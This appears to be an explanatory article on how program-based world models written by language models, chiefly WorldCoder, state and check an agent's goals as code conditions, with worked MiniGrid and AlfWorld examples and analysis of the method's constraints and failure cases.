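# Stating and checking an agent's goals as conditions on a program world model

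## What does it mean to state a goal over a world model's variables?

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that takes the present situation and a possible action and predicts the situation that will follow. Many world models are neural networks, which compute their predictions from numerical weights. In newer work, the agent builds its world model as an ordinary computer program, usually written by a large language model (an AI system that writes text and code). The program has named variables for things like an object's position, its colour, or whether a door is open, so a person or a language model can write the agent's goal as a true-or-false condition on those variables. The agent can then run a plan inside the program and test the condition before acting in its real environment.

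But the agent learns the program from limited experience, so the program may be wrong. A plan that passes the test has passed only inside the program. The central question about the method is how much we can infer from such a pass about the real environment.

### States, transitions, rewards and goal conditions

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that writes its world model in Python. The paper's definitions follow the usual ones in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the consequences of their actions.

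A *state* is the values of all the program's variables at one moment. In WorldCoder, a state is a set of objects. Every object has a name and an x and y position, and some types have more fields. A door, for example, has fields for whether it is open and whether it is locked. An *action* is a move available to the agent, such as turning left. The *transition function* T: S × A → S takes a state and an action and returns the next state, where S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. Tang and colleagues consider only deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, so the function returns a single next state and no probabilities.

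The *reward function* takes the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. It returns a number and a "done" flag, which marks that the agent has reached the goal and the episode (one attempt at the task) is over. Each instruction has its own reward function, but all instructions share the same transition function, so an agent that has learned how doors and keys work can take on a new task without relearning this.

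A *goal condition* is a predicate, a function that returns true if the agent has reached the goal and false otherwise. In WorldCoder, this condition is part of the reward function, which returns a numerical reward and a flag for whether the episode has ended. The agent has reached the goal when the reward is positive and the flag is true.

The last part is the *planner*, a search procedure that tries out sequences of actions in the program without interacting with the environment. To test a plan a₁, …, aₙ from the agent's starting state s₀, the planner uses the program to compute s₁ = T(s₀, a₁), then s₂ = T(s₁, a₂), and so on up to sₙ. The plan passes the *goal check* if the goal condition is true of sₙ.

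Some goals can't be checked from the final state alone. One of WorldCoder's tasks in AlfWorld, a simulated household, is to put a hot egg in the fridge. The reward function the language model wrote for this task first checks that the latest action was a "put" action with an egg as the object and a fridge as the destination, and only then checks that the egg is in the fridge and hot. Because it depends on the action as well as the state, it is a condition on a transition. A rule such as "never enter this cell" applies to every state the agent passes through, so it needs a *trajectory condition*, which takes the whole sequence of states as input.

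### How a condition differs from an instruction and from a score

People usually give an agent its task in words. The sentence "pick up the green box" doesn't specify which box the speaker wants if there are two green ones, whether holding it for a moment is enough, or what the agent may disturb on the way. A goal condition settles these questions, sometimes without anyone noticing that they were open. If the condition is "the agent carries a green box", then any green box will do, a moment's hold is enough, and nothing else in the room matters.

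The advantage of such a condition is that a computer can evaluate it. If an agent's goal is stated in words, a language model or a person must judge whether each predicted state satisfies it, and that judgement can vary from one reading to the next. A fixed condition always gives the same answer for the same state, and anyone who reads code can see which variables the answer depends on. However, the condition can use only variables that the state contains. For example, if no variable records how roughly the agent handles the box, the condition cannot require the agent to handle it gently.

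A learned numerical reward, by contrast, typically comes from a neural network that developers fit to examples or to people's ratings. The network returns a score for a situation. Higher is better, but the score doesn't define when the task is finished, so someone has to choose a threshold. It is also hard to tell from the network's weights why it gave a particular score.

Even a simple reward formula can combine whether an agent succeeded with how quickly it did so. In the box-fetching task of MiniGrid, a suite of small grid games that the Farama Foundation maintains, the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for a success and 0 for a failure, according to the foundation's *Unlock Pickup* page. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that succeeds on its second step receives 0.982, and one that succeeds on its last receives 0.1. A goal condition records only whether the agent succeeded.

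A plan that ends one step short of the box gets the same "false" as a plan that spins on the spot, so a planner that has only the condition can't tell whether it is getting closer to the goal. For the longer AlfWorld tasks, Tang and colleagues gave their planner a second score to guide the search, based on how much the text describing a plan overlaps with the text of the goal. The condition still determined whether a plan had succeeded.

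### From STRIPS to Python

The practice of stating goals as conditions is much older than language models. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published STRIPS, a planning program that became associated with the institute's robot Shakey. STRIPS represented the world as a set of logical statements. Each action had preconditions, which had to hold before the robot could take it, and a list of the statements it made true or false. The goal was also a logical statement, and planning meant finding actions that would make it true.

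The Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, appeared in 1998 and gave researchers a common notation for such problems, so that they could run different planners on the same tasks. It kept the preconditions and effects, and it has a separate place for the goal. With suitable definitions, the goal of holding a green box looks like this in PDDL:

```
(exists (?b - box) (and (green ?b) (holding ?b)))
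```

In both systems, a human expert normally wrote both the goal and the description of the actions. Planners used that description without checking it, so the expert was responsible for its accuracy. If it was accurate, a plan that reached the goal according to the description would also reach it in the world.

In reinforcement learning, agents learn from experience how their environment behaves. The standard framework, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards, but a state can be a bare label with no internal structure. In 2008 Carlos Diuk, Andre Cohen and Michael Littman proposed the object-oriented Markov decision process, in which a state is a collection of objects with attributes. An agent could then learn a rule about walls in general instead of learning about each location separately. Once a state contains a box with a colour, a goal condition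 can also mention the box and its colour. Tang and colleagues note that their own states fit this scheme.

Language models made it practical to write the whole world model in a general-purpose programming language. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea independently of WorldCoder at about the same time. Its world models are Python classes with a single function, step(), which takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and the done flag. PDDL, the older notation, is still used alongside Python. *AGENT2WORLD* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of predicates, a set of actions and a transition function, and its system can produce one in either language. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), groups all such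 work under "code-as-world-model". The language model writes the simulation in this approach, whereas in the rival approach it predicts what happens next itself, one query at a time.

Unlike PDDL, Python can express almost any rule a programmer can think of. The larger change, though, is that no expert has certified the transition function or the goal condition. WorldCoder's language model writes both, basing the transition function on a modest number of observed moves.

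### A worked example: the green box

MiniGrid is simple enough that you can follow a goal check by hand. *BabyAI* (2018), a paper on a language-learning platform built on MiniGrid, describes the world as a square grid in which each tile holds at most one object. The objects are walls, doors, keys, balls, boxes and goal squares, and they come in six colours. The agent can stand only on an empty tile or in an open doorway. In the full Unlock Pickup task, it has to unlock a door and then pick up a box of a given colour in the room beyond. This example leaves out the door and key but keeps the mission "pick up the green box".

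The agent stands at position (1, 2), facing right, with empty hands. Cell (2, 2) is empty, and the green box is at (3, 2). In the format that WorldCoder uses, and with the surrounding walls left out, the state is this list:

```
Agent(1, 2, direction=(1, 0), carrying=None)
Box(3, 2, color=green)
```

The first two numbers in each line are x and y. The direction (1, 0) means that a step forward adds 1 to x and 0 to y. Cell (2, 2) does not appear because nothing is in it. The goal condition takes one line of Python:

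```
isinstance(agent.carrying, Box) and agent.carrying.color == "green"
```

The part before "and" tests whether the agent is holding a box, and the part after it tests the box's colour. Python skips the colour test if the first part is false, so there is no error when the agent is holding nothing. The language model in WorldCoder wrote nearly the same test for this mission.

The plan is "move forward, pick up". Under correct MiniGrid rules the program computes the following:

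| Moment | Agent's position | agent.carrying | Green box | Goal condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | None | in the list, at (3, 2) | False |
| After "move forward" | (2, 2) | None | in the list, at (3, 2) | False |
| After "pick up" | (2, 2) | the green Box | gone from the list, now in the agent's hands | True |

Moving forward changes only the agent's x position, and the condition does not depend on it. Picking up works on the cell in front of the agent, which is now (3, 2). This changes agent.carrying, so the condition becomes true and the plan passes.

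A score can treat the same plan differently. Before the WorldCoder agent had earned any reward, its language model guessed a reward function for this mission. The guess, which Tang and colleagues print, gives 1 for any move that brings the agent closer to the box, 0 for a turn, −0.01 for a move that makes no progress, and 100 with the done flag for the pick-up. Here "move forward" would earn 1 immediately, with the done flag still false. If a planner added up these rewards without discounting for delay, the agent could turn round, step away, turn back and step forward again, gaining a net 0.99 over six actions. It could repeat this as often as time allowed before picking up the box. This does not affect WorldCoder's definition of success, because a positive reward without the done flag does not count as reaching the goal.

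### What has to hold for the check to be right about the world

The "True" in the bottom row of the table is a fact about a program. It is a reliable guide to what will happen in the actual game only if three conditions all hold.

**The condition must match what the person meant.** In the guessed reward function, for example, the comment above the final test reads "If the agent picks up the green box", but the code checks only whether the agent is carrying something green. Carrying a green key would therefore earn the 100 points and end the episode. The later version, which the agent went on to use, also checks that the object is a box.

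**The program must predict correctly along the plan.** Errors about lava or balls don't affect this check, since the plan meets neither, but an error on the route can make the result wrong. At one stage, WorldCoder's transition function stopped the agent only at walls. If a locked door stood in cell (2, 2), a program with that rule and a correct rule for picking things up would move the agent into the doorway and evaluate the condition as true. In the game, the agent would stay at (1, 2) with nothing in its hands.

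**The variables must match the real situation.** If they list a grey box as green, even a perfect program and a perfect condition will give the wrong answer. This is a minor concern in MiniGrid, because the game reports the type and colour of the object on each tile. Dainese and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent can observe the full state. Outside such games, this requirement is hard to meet. Tang and colleagues list the need for symbolic, discrete states among the limitations of their method. They call a pretrained object detector the obvious remedy, but a detector can misread a scene.

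Together these conditions are sufficient. If the variables match reality at the start and the program predicts each step correctly, they still match after every step, including the last. The goal condition is then true of the real final state, and if it captures what the person meant, the person has what they asked for.

They are not necessary, because errors can cancel out. At another stage, WorldCoder's program let the agent walk onto objects and pick up only what lay in its own cell. In that program, the plan "move forward, move forward, pick up" puts the agent on top of the box at (3, 2) and makes the condition true. In MiniGrid, the box blocks the second move, so the agent stays at (2, 2) and "pick up" takes the box from the cell in front. The plan works, but the program was wrong about both moving and picking up, so the pass was correct by luck and gave no good reason to expect success.

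## How does WorldCoder turn an instruction into a goal condition?

A WorldCoder agent starts with an instruction in English, such as "pick up the green box", and a short record of what happened when it acted. It doesn't have the finished goal condition or the correct rules of movement that the green-box example started with. Its language model uses the instruction and the record to write the transition function and the reward function. The agent then tests the resulting program against two logical constraints. The program must agree with the record, and it must allow at least one way to reach the goal.

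### One set of rules, many goals

Tang and colleagues describe the task as a contextual Markov decision process, a family of decision problems that share most of their parts. The *context* c is an instruction from the set C of possible instructions, and only the reward function depends on c.

The agent's program approximates the transition function and the reward functions. Hats mark the learned versions:

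```
T̂ : S × A → S
R̂ : C → (S × A × S → ℝ × {0, 1})
```

The second line has two arrows because R̂ works in two stages. It takes an instruction and returns the reward function for that instruction, with the done flag written as 1 for true and 0 for false. In practice, R̂ is a collection of Python functions, one for each instruction. The goal condition for instruction c follows directly from its function:

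```
G_c(s, a, s′) is true when R̂(c)(s, a, s′) = (r, 1) and r > 0
```

The later agent *OPINE-World* (2026) reverses this order. Its language model first writes a true-or-false goal predicate, and the program then computes the reward from it.

Because T̂ and R̂ are separate, an agent given a new instruction can keep T̂ and add one function to R̂. Tang and colleagues report that this takes at most one query to the language model per new task, once the agent has learned how its world works. However, the separation also means that even a thousand correct predictions from T̂ are no evidence that a new goal condition written by the language model is right.

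In the experiments, the environment has a true reward function for every instruction and returns a reward and a flag after each action, so the agent can find out that its goal condition was wrong. An agent that works for a person outside a game often has no such reward function to check its goal condition against.

### The two constraints

The agent stores each action it takes as a record (s, a, r, s′, c, d): the state, the action, the reward, the next state, the instruction and the done flag. D is the set of all records. The *data-fit constraint*, φ₁, is:

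```
φ₁(D, T̂, R̂):  for every (s, a, r, s′, c, d) in D,
               T̂(s, a) = s′  and  R̂(c)(s, a, s′) = (r, d)
```

The program satisfies the constraint only if it reproduces every recorded next state, reward and flag exactly. The finished MiniGrid reward functions in the paper all return 1 for a success, so the recorded rewards presumably didn't depend on the number of steps taken. MiniGrid's usual reward shrinks with each step, and no function of s, a and s′ can reproduce it because it depends on the step count.

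Data fit alone is too weak to produce a goal condition. Until the agent succeeds for the first time, no record shows what success looks like, and a reward function that always returns (0, False) may fit everything. The *optimism constraint*, φ₂, rules that function out. It applies to each episode's starting state s₀ and instruction c:

```
φ₂(s₀, c, T̂, R̂):  there are actions and states a₁, s₁, …, aₗ, sₗ such that
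                   T̂(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) = sᵢ  for every i from 1 to l,  and
                   R̂(c)(sₗ₋₁, aₗ, sₗ) = (r, 1)  for some r > 0
```

In words, at least one plan must pass the goal check. The name comes from a reinforcement learning principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty. When the evidence leaves several possibilities open, the agent acts on one in which it can get reward. If that possibility is wrong, the agent finds out by trying. Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of actions this takes, assuming, among other things, that the agent could write a program that expresses the true rules.

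Neither constraint depends on what the instruction means. In both formulas, c is only a label that picks out a function. Suppose the agent has turned in place a few times but has never moved. A function for "pick up the green box" that returns a reward the first time the agent's position changes would then satisfy both constraints, as long as the program includes a rule for moving. Until the game gives a reward, only the language model's reading of the instruction connects the English words to the Python test.

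Tang and colleagues treat some of this freedom as an advantage. They imagine an agent that is told to "open the door with the key" but has never earned a reward or even found the key. The optimism constraint could then favour a reward function that rewards touching the key. The game gives no such reward, but expecting one leads the agent to find the key. To satisfy φ₂ as written, the function would also have to set the done flag when the agent touches the key, so the program would count the instruction as carried out. At this stage, the goal condition can be a useful guess about what to try next even if it is wrong about what the person asked for.

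### The main loop and the repair loop

The agent's main loop has four steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent reads the instruction and stores it with the starting state.
2. Before each action, it tests both constraints. If either fails and the agent has recorded at least 10 actions, the language model revises the program.
3. With a probability of 5%, the agent takes a random action. Otherwise, the planner searches the program for a plan and the agent takes the next step of it.
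4. The agent records what happened and goes back to step 2, until the episode ends.

A new instruction always violates the optimism constraint, because R̂ has no function for it yet. This violation causes WorldCoder to write a goal condition. *CASSANDRA* (2026), which adapts WorldCoder to compare it with another method, describes the same two triggers for revision: the planner finds no plan that satisfies the goal, or the program disagrees with a recorded transition. In the second case, the language model repairs the transition function and the reward function independently.

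The language model rarely gets the whole program right in one attempt, so it receives its earlier code together with a case that the code got wrong, and it tries again. This produces many candidate programs, and WorldCoder uses an algorithm called REx to choose which one to revise next. REx balances revising the program that passes the most tests against revising one that has been revised less (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*).

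For WorldCoder, the measure of how promising a program looks is:

```
h = (records explained + F × starting points with a reachable goal)
    ÷ (all records + all starting points)
```

F is 1 if the program explains every record and 0 otherwise. With 40 records and 2 starting points, a program that explains 39 records and can reach the goal from both starting points scores 39/42, or about 0.93. A program that explains all 40 records but can't reach the goal from either starting point scores 40/42, or about 0.95. Reaching goals adds nothing to the score until the program explains every record, which discourages the language model from misrepresenting past data to make a goal reachable. *Twin* (2026), a later agent, acts only once its program fits the data perfectly, and it leaves the search for a reachable goal to planning.

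Tang and colleagues allowed at most 50 requests to the language model for each revision. Their pseudocode contains no further test before the agent acts, so an agent that runs out of requests can act on a program that still violates a constraint.

### Four prompts that shape the reward function

WorldCoder uses six prompts. Two concern only the transition function. The other four affect the reward function and differ in the evidence they give the language model.

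When the agent has no reward function to start from, the language model writes one from recorded transitions. The prompt contains the mission, seven transitions picked at random, a short description of what changed in each, and a code template. In the printed example, the mission is "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". The agent has turned, tried to toggle something, tried to drop something and done nothing, and all seven transitions show a reward of 0 and a flag set to false. The language model therefore has to base its code for success on the wording of the mission and what it learned about such games in training.

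When a reward function makes a wrong prediction, the language model repairs it using a second prompt. The prompt contains the current code, a few records that the code predicts correctly, one that it doesn't, and the wrong output or error message. In the example for the same mission, the code gives −0.1 whenever an action changes nothing, but the game gave 0, so the language model has to correct the −0.1. The counterexample is unrelated to the code's test for success, which is whether the agent stands on a goal square.

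That test also covers only half of the mission, since it doesn't check whether the agent used the key or opened the door. In the level shown, this makes no difference under correct rules, because a wall with a locked door separates the agent from the goal. But if the program let the agent walk through locked doors, a plan could reach the goal square without the key and still pass the test.

The third prompt adapts earlier reward functions to a new goal. For the mission "pick up the yellow box", it gives the language model finished functions for the grey, purple and green boxes. The model must explain, case by case, when the new function should return a positive reward and when it should set the flag. In this example, a correct answer changes one colour name. Tang and colleagues state that the method assumes similar instructions have similar reward functions. If the earlier functions share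 a mistake, the new one will probably contain it too.

The last prompt applies when the program offers no way to reach the goal. The language model receives the entire program, the mission, the starting state, the seven possible actions and the criterion for success. It must identify which subgoals the agent would have to achieve and what the code lacks. In the printed example, the transition function has no rule for moving forward, and the reward function returns 0 in every case, even when the agent is on the goal square. The language model may change either function or both, but it must keep the program consistent with the earlier records.

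Given this prompt, the language model can make the goal reachable by writing a better rule of movement, inventing one, or writing a goal condition that is easier to satisfy.

### A draft that accepts a green key

Tang and colleagues show the stages one agent went through in the Unlock Pickup task, where it had to unlock a door and pick up the green box behind it. The agent began with no program. Its initial random actions only turned it around, so its first transition function covered only turning. Its first reward function was a guess based on the mission text.

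That guess is the draft, described earlier, whose comment mentions the green box while its code tests only for something green. The draft has a second fault, which comes from the order of its steps. If the action changed anything, the code first looks up the agent and the box in the list of objects, both before and after the action. It then tests whether the agent has moved closer to the box, next whether it has turned, and only after that whether it is carrying something green. The lookup takes the first item from a list of all the boxes in the next state:

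```
get_entities_by_name(next_state, "Box")[0]
```

When the agent picks up the box, the box leaves the list of objects. The level has only one box, so the list of boxes is now empty. Reading the first item of an empty list raises an error in Python, so the draft fails on the action it was meant to reward.

The later version checks whether the object the agent is carrying is a green box, instead of looking for the box in the room. The table compares the two versions. Its values come from tracing the printed code by hand, and Tang and colleagues do not report running the draft on these cases.

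| What the agent does | First draft returns | Later version returns |
|---|---|---|
| Steps closer to the box | 1, False | 0, False |
| Picks up a red key | −0.01, False | 0, False |
| Picks up a green key | 100, True | 0, False |
| Picks up the green box | nothing (error) | 1, True |

In the third row, the agent picks up the key. This changes the state, so the first test doesn't apply. The box is still in the room, so the lookup works. The agent has neither moved nor turned. The code then reaches its colour test and returns success because the agent is holding a green object.

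So the draft is both too strict and too lax, because no plan can succeed by taking the box, but a plan can succeed by taking a green key. Suppose the agent's program already had correct rules for moving and picking things up. If the key is red, nothing the agent can do satisfies the draft, so the optimism constraint fails and the language model must revise the program. If the key is green, the plan "walk to the key and pick it up" satisfies the draft, so the constraint holds and doesn't expose the mistake.

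In the second case, the agent would discover the mistake by acting. It would pick up the green key and receive a reward of 0 and a false flag, where the program had predicted 100 and true. This record would violate the data-fit constraint and trigger the repair prompt. The agent would have wasted very little effort, since it needed the key for the door anyway.

In the actual run printed in the paper, however, the language model replaced the draft while trying to make the goal reachable, before the agent had picked up anything. At that point no record contradicted the colour test, and neither constraint required the new version to check for a box. The language model seems to have simply written a better test the second time. Tang and colleagues label this version as already correct.

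All the later changes in the printed run are to the transition function. The two wrong rules from the earlier examples, on moving and on picking things up, led the agent to try to walk through the locked door and later to step onto the key. The program then had some details of opening the door wrong, and finally it wrongly allowed the agent to pick up the box while holding the key. Each time, the game's response gave the agent a counterexample. The last revision required the agent to put one object down before picking up another, and the agent then succeeded.

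### Why the optimism constraint misses lax conditions

The draft's behaviour illustrates a general rule that loosening a goal condition can never turn a pass into a failure under the optimism constraint, but tightening one can. Every transition that satisfies a strict condition, such as "carries a green box", also satisfies a looser version of it, such as "carries something green". Any plan in the program that reaches the strict goal therefore also reaches the looser one.

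The constraint rejects only conditions that no plan can satisfy, such as one that requires the agent to hold two objects at once when the program allows only one. It therefore accepts conditions that are far too easy. Even a condition that is always true passes if the agent can take at least one action.

The constraint also fails to rule out many conditions that are somewhat too strict. For example, a goal condition might require the agent to hold the green box while facing right, which is more than the instruction requires. The constraint would accept this condition because the agent could still satisfy it.

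The data-fit constraint has to exclude conditions that are too lax. It requires the condition to be false for every recorded transition that the game did not count as a success. One such record is enough to exclude the always-true condition, but "carries something green" is excluded only after the agent has carried something green that isn't the box. The condition must also be true for every recorded success, which would help exclude conditions that are too strict, but WorldCoder's agent has no recorded successes at the start. Other methods begin with such examples. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer reward functions, also written as code, from the recorded behaviour of experts.

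When the optimism constraint fails, the failure doesn't show which part of the program is at fault. In the AlfWorld program that Tang and colleagues print, for example, the function for the "heat" action is an empty placeholder, with a comment that assumes an implementation similar to an earlier one. Judging from the code, heating an egg in this program returns no next state, so no plan could put a hot egg in the fridge if the egg starts out cold. Perhaps the program comes from a task that needed no heating. The goal condition for the hot-egg task is reasonable, but combined with this heat function it would violate the constraint, and a careless revision could satisfy the constraint by dropping the requirement that the egg be hot.

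An instruction that the agent can't carry out raises the same difficulty. If the mission is "pick up the green box" and the room contains only a grey one, the correct program has no plan that reaches the goal, so it violates the optimism constraint. The language model can satisfy the constraint by writing a false program that accepts the grey box or invents a way to change its colour. Tang and colleagues' experiments use tasks that have a solution, so they do not test how often this happens.

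### What the experiments found

Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder with GPT-4 in three environments, running the experiments three times with different random seeds. Because the results date from 2024 and use only three seeds, the success rates are at best a rough guide to what current models would achieve. However, the one-way effect of the optimism constraint follows from its definition, so it applies to any language model.

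In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the instruction was only "win the game". The agent built its world model within its first 50 actions and could then solve basic levels, including levels with more boxes than it had trained on. It failed on very hard levels, with five or more boxes, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the planner rather than the world model. The printed reward function subtracts 0.1 for every move, adds 1 when a box reaches a target, subtracts 1 when a box leaves one, and adds 10 and sets the done flag when all the boxes are on targets. Placing the first of two boxes therefore returns a reward of 0.9, but the done flag stays false because the second box is not yet on a target.

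The optimism constraint made little difference in Sokoban. The game gives small rewards along the way, so random moves soon produce records that the language model can use to work out the reward function.

GPT-4's training data certainly included material about Sokoban, and Tang and colleagues say this is almost surely an important reason WorldCoder learned the game quickly. They offer two pieces of evidence that it isn't the only reason. ReAct, in which the language model reasons about each move and chooses it directly, had the same background knowledge but solved only 15% (± 8 percentage points) of basic levels. WorldCoder also learned a modified game with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them.

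MiniGrid is a better test of how the agent handles instructions, because it pays a reward only at the end. The agent went through five environments in a fixed order and kept its code from one to the next:

| Environment | Example instruction | What the agent had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | "get to the green goal square" | everything |
| Door Key | "use the key to open the door and get to the goal" | how keys and doors work |
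| Unlock | "open the door" | a new goal only |
| Fetch | "fetch a green ball" | a new goal and new rules |
| Unlock Pickup | "pick up the red box" | new rules |

The third environment is the most informative about goal conditions because it contains nothing the agent hasn't already met in the second. The agent should therefore be able to follow the new instruction at once if the language model writes a suitable reward function. WorldCoder did this without further learning from the environment, but only with the optimism constraint.

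Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler version, "prompt4reward", which prompts GPT-4 for a new reward function whenever a new goal arrives but doesn't test whether the program can reach that goal. This version had trouble following new instructions, including in the move from the second environment to the third. The result surprised Tang and colleagues, who conclude that the optimism constraint corrects mistakes in the reward functions GPT-4 writes.

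The conclusion is plausible, but the constraint can detect only some kinds of mistake. It can catch a function that crashes on success, like the first draft for the green box, or one that tests for a door state that never occurs, but not one that gives the reward too early. The experiment doesn't show how many of GPT-4's goal conditions were too lax, because it measures how often the agent solved its tasks, and Tang and colleagues do not classify the faulty functions.

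When the agent had to learn each environment from scratch, it solved the harder ones only with the optimism constraint. In Unlock Pickup, the agent learned a correct world model in at most 100 actions. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network by trial and error, hadn't solved this environment after 3 × 10⁸ actions. In most of the other environments, PPO needed between 10⁴ and 10⁵ actions to learn workable behaviour.

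PPO received the same symbolic description of the state as WorldCoder but started without any knowledge of keys and doors. WorldCoder's language model, GPT-4, had learned in training that keys open doors, and its training data may have included MiniGrid's code, which has been public since 2018. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of this knowledge and WorldCoder's method of turning it into code and testing it, without separating the two. WorldCoder without the optimism constraint is a fairer comparison in this respect because it used the same language model. Like PPO, it failed in Unlock Pickup.

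AlfWorld, the simulated household, has more kinds of objects and longer tasks, such as heating or cooling something before putting it away. The agent solved none of these tasks without the optimism constraint, but with it the agent typically succeeded in its first episode after about 20 exploratory steps. The finished program had more than 250 lines.

The program could still be wrong after the agent succeeded in the first episode. Tang and colleagues label their learning curves with what the agent learned and when. Nearly all the labels name household rules, such as that the agent can't take things out of a closed container or that a cooled object is no longer hot, but one reads "reward-correction". They don't say what the error was, but these corrections came from the agent's experience in the household. At least one goal condition seems to have been wrong even though it was good enough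 for the agent to plan with.

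## How can one tell whether a goal condition says what was meant?

A goal condition can satisfy both of WorldCoder's constraints and still misstate what the person asked for, because the constraints treat the instruction as a label. To find such a mistake, someone has to compare the condition with the person's intention. The form of the condition matters because two conditions about the same objects can describe different goals.

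### Four forms of condition

The simplest form looks only at the last state of a plan. The green-box test from the first worked example has this form. Here it is as a function, with a helper, `agent(s)`, that finds the agent in state s:

```
def holds_green_box(s):
    item = agent(s).carrying
    return isinstance(item, Box) and item.color == "green"
```

A plan passes if this function returns true at the end, whatever happened on the way. If the agent is already holding the green box at the start, it has nothing left to do.

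A condition on one transition can pick out an event. "Pick up the green box" arguably describes an event, and a test for it compares the states before and after an action:

```
def picks_up_green_box(before, action, after):
    return not holds_green_box(before) and holds_green_box(after)
```

Testing for the name of the action can give a false positive. An agent that already holds the green box can try "pick up" again. Nothing changes, but a test for "the action was pick up and the agent now holds a green box" still returns true.

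The comparison also works only if the program does not change the earlier state. The final MiniGrid program in Tang and colleagues' paper copies the list of objects but not the objects themselves, so when it puts a box in the agent's hands, the agent in the old list is holding the box too. `picks_up_green_box` can therefore never return true with this program unless the surrounding code copies the whole state first. Their AlfWorld program avoids the problem by copying everything before making a change.

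A trajectory condition takes the list of all the states the agent passes through:

```
def never(test, states):
    return not any(test(s) for s in states)

def before(first, second, states):
    return all(any(first(s) for s in states[:i])
               for i in range(len(states)) if second(states[i]))
```

With suitable tests, `never(in_lava, states)` is true if the agent is never in the lava. `before(door_open, holds_green_box, states)` is true if the agent never holds the green box, or if the door was open at some moment before it first did. "Always" doesn't need a separate function, since a test is always true if its opposite is never true.

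Two older notations express the same kinds of rule. PDDL3, an extension of PDDL for the 2006 international planning competition, lets a problem file contain constraints on the whole plan. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977 for reasoning about running programs, uses the symbols G (always), F (at some point) and U (until).

| Rule | PDDL3 | Linear temporal logic |
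|---|---|---|
| Never enter cell c | (always (not (at c))) | G ¬at(c) |
| Hold the key at some point | (sometime (holding key)) | F holding(key) |
| Open the door before holding the box | (sometime-before (holding box) (open door)) | ¬holding(box) U open(door) |

Both formulas in the last row are natural translations of "before", but they give different results when the door is closed and the agent stands still. The PDDL3 version is true because the agent never holds the box and so never breaks the rule. The temporal logic version is false because "until" requires the door to open eventually.

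WorldCoder's reward functions take only one transition at a time, so they can't directly evaluate a condition on a whole trajectory. The usual remedy is to add a memory variable. For example, the agent's code could set `entered_c` to true when the agent enters cell c and never reset it. The rule would then be a simple test on the last state. The game doesn't provide this variable, so the code must update it during both planning and acting.

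The last form requires things to stay as they were:

```
def others_unchanged(start, end, exceptions):
    return all(obj in end for obj in start
               if obj.name not in exceptions)
```

In WorldCoder's format, two objects are equal only if all their fields match, so moving a key or opening a door counts as a change. The condition that nothing changes except the agent and the box suits the simple room from the first example. No plan can satisfy it in the full Unlock Pickup task, because the agent has to unlock the door and can't lock it again in MiniGrid. Someone has to add the door to the exceptions, but the condition then lets the agent leave the door in any state.

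### The hot egg

WorldCoder's condition for "put a hot egg in fridge" tests whether the egg is hot only once, in the state immediately after a "put" action. In the printed AlfWorld program, a hot egg stays hot until the agent uses the "cool" action. The table compares three plans under that rule:

| Plan | At the end, a hot egg is in the fridge | The last action put a hot egg in the fridge | Some action put a hot egg in the fridge |
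|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the egg, put it in the fridge | True | True | True |
| Heat the egg, put it in the fridge, close the door | True | False | True |
| Heat the egg, put it in the fridge, take it out | False | False | True |

If the fridge cooled its contents, as real fridges do, the test in the first column would also become false for the plan that closes the door. Someone who gives this instruction probably wants the egg to be hot when it goes in and to be in the fridge at the end. Checking both requires the test in the last column and a separate test on the final state.

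WorldCoder uses the condition in the middle column and ends the episode at the first success. In its program, the agent can't put anything into a closed fridge, so every plan that passes ends with the door open.

The instruction doesn't mention the door, so this may not matter in AlfWorld. But if somebody added "the fridge is closed" to the condition, no plan could pass, because the last action would have to be a "put", which needs an open door. To require a closed door, they would have to change the form of the condition as well as its content.

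### What the variables leave out

The language model may write a goal condition even when the program lacks a variable that the condition needs. Objects in the AlfWorld program have fields for whether they are hot, cool and clean, but no field for temperature. For "put a warm egg in the fridge", a language model might test that the egg is neither hot nor cool. An egg that nobody has heated or cooled also passes this test, because both fields start out empty.

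The same line of code can also change meaning when the language model rewrites the rest of the program. In the Unlock Pickup run that Tang and colleagues print, one version of the transition function sets a door's state to "unlocked" when the agent uses the key, and the next version sets it to "open". Suppose the instruction had been "open the door" and the goal condition had tested for "unlocked". The condition would have worked with the first version, but with the second it could never become true for a door that starts locked. The optimism constraint would catch this mistake, because the goal would become unreachable.

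The constraint wouldn't catch a change that leaves the goal reachable. In AlfWorld, the agent learned from experience that a cooled object is no longer hot. In a program without that rule, an egg that the agent has heated and then cooled still counts as hot, and putting it in the fridge satisfies the hot-egg condition. Once the program has the rule, the same actions no longer satisfy the condition, although nobody has edited it. A goal condition therefore needs rechecking after each revision of the program.

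### Predicates that a language model invents

If the program lacks a variable, one can sometimes compute it from the variables the program has. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoryCoder-2, an agent whose language model invents predicates this way.

TheoryCoder-2 plans on two levels. The language model (GPT-4o) writes PDDL files with abstract actions such as "unlock", predicates such as "unlocked", and a goal that uses those predicates. A standard planning program then finds a sequence of abstract actions that reaches the goal. For each abstract action, the agent searches a Python world model for basic moves, such as turning or stepping forward, that bring about the action's effect.

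To recognise the effect, the agent needs a way to test whether "unlocked" is true of a raw state, which is a dictionary of object names and positions. The language model therefore also writes a Python function for each predicate that takes the raw state and returns true or false. If a function is wrong, the agent may stop too early or never recognise that it has succeeded, even if the PDDL goal is exactly what the person wanted.

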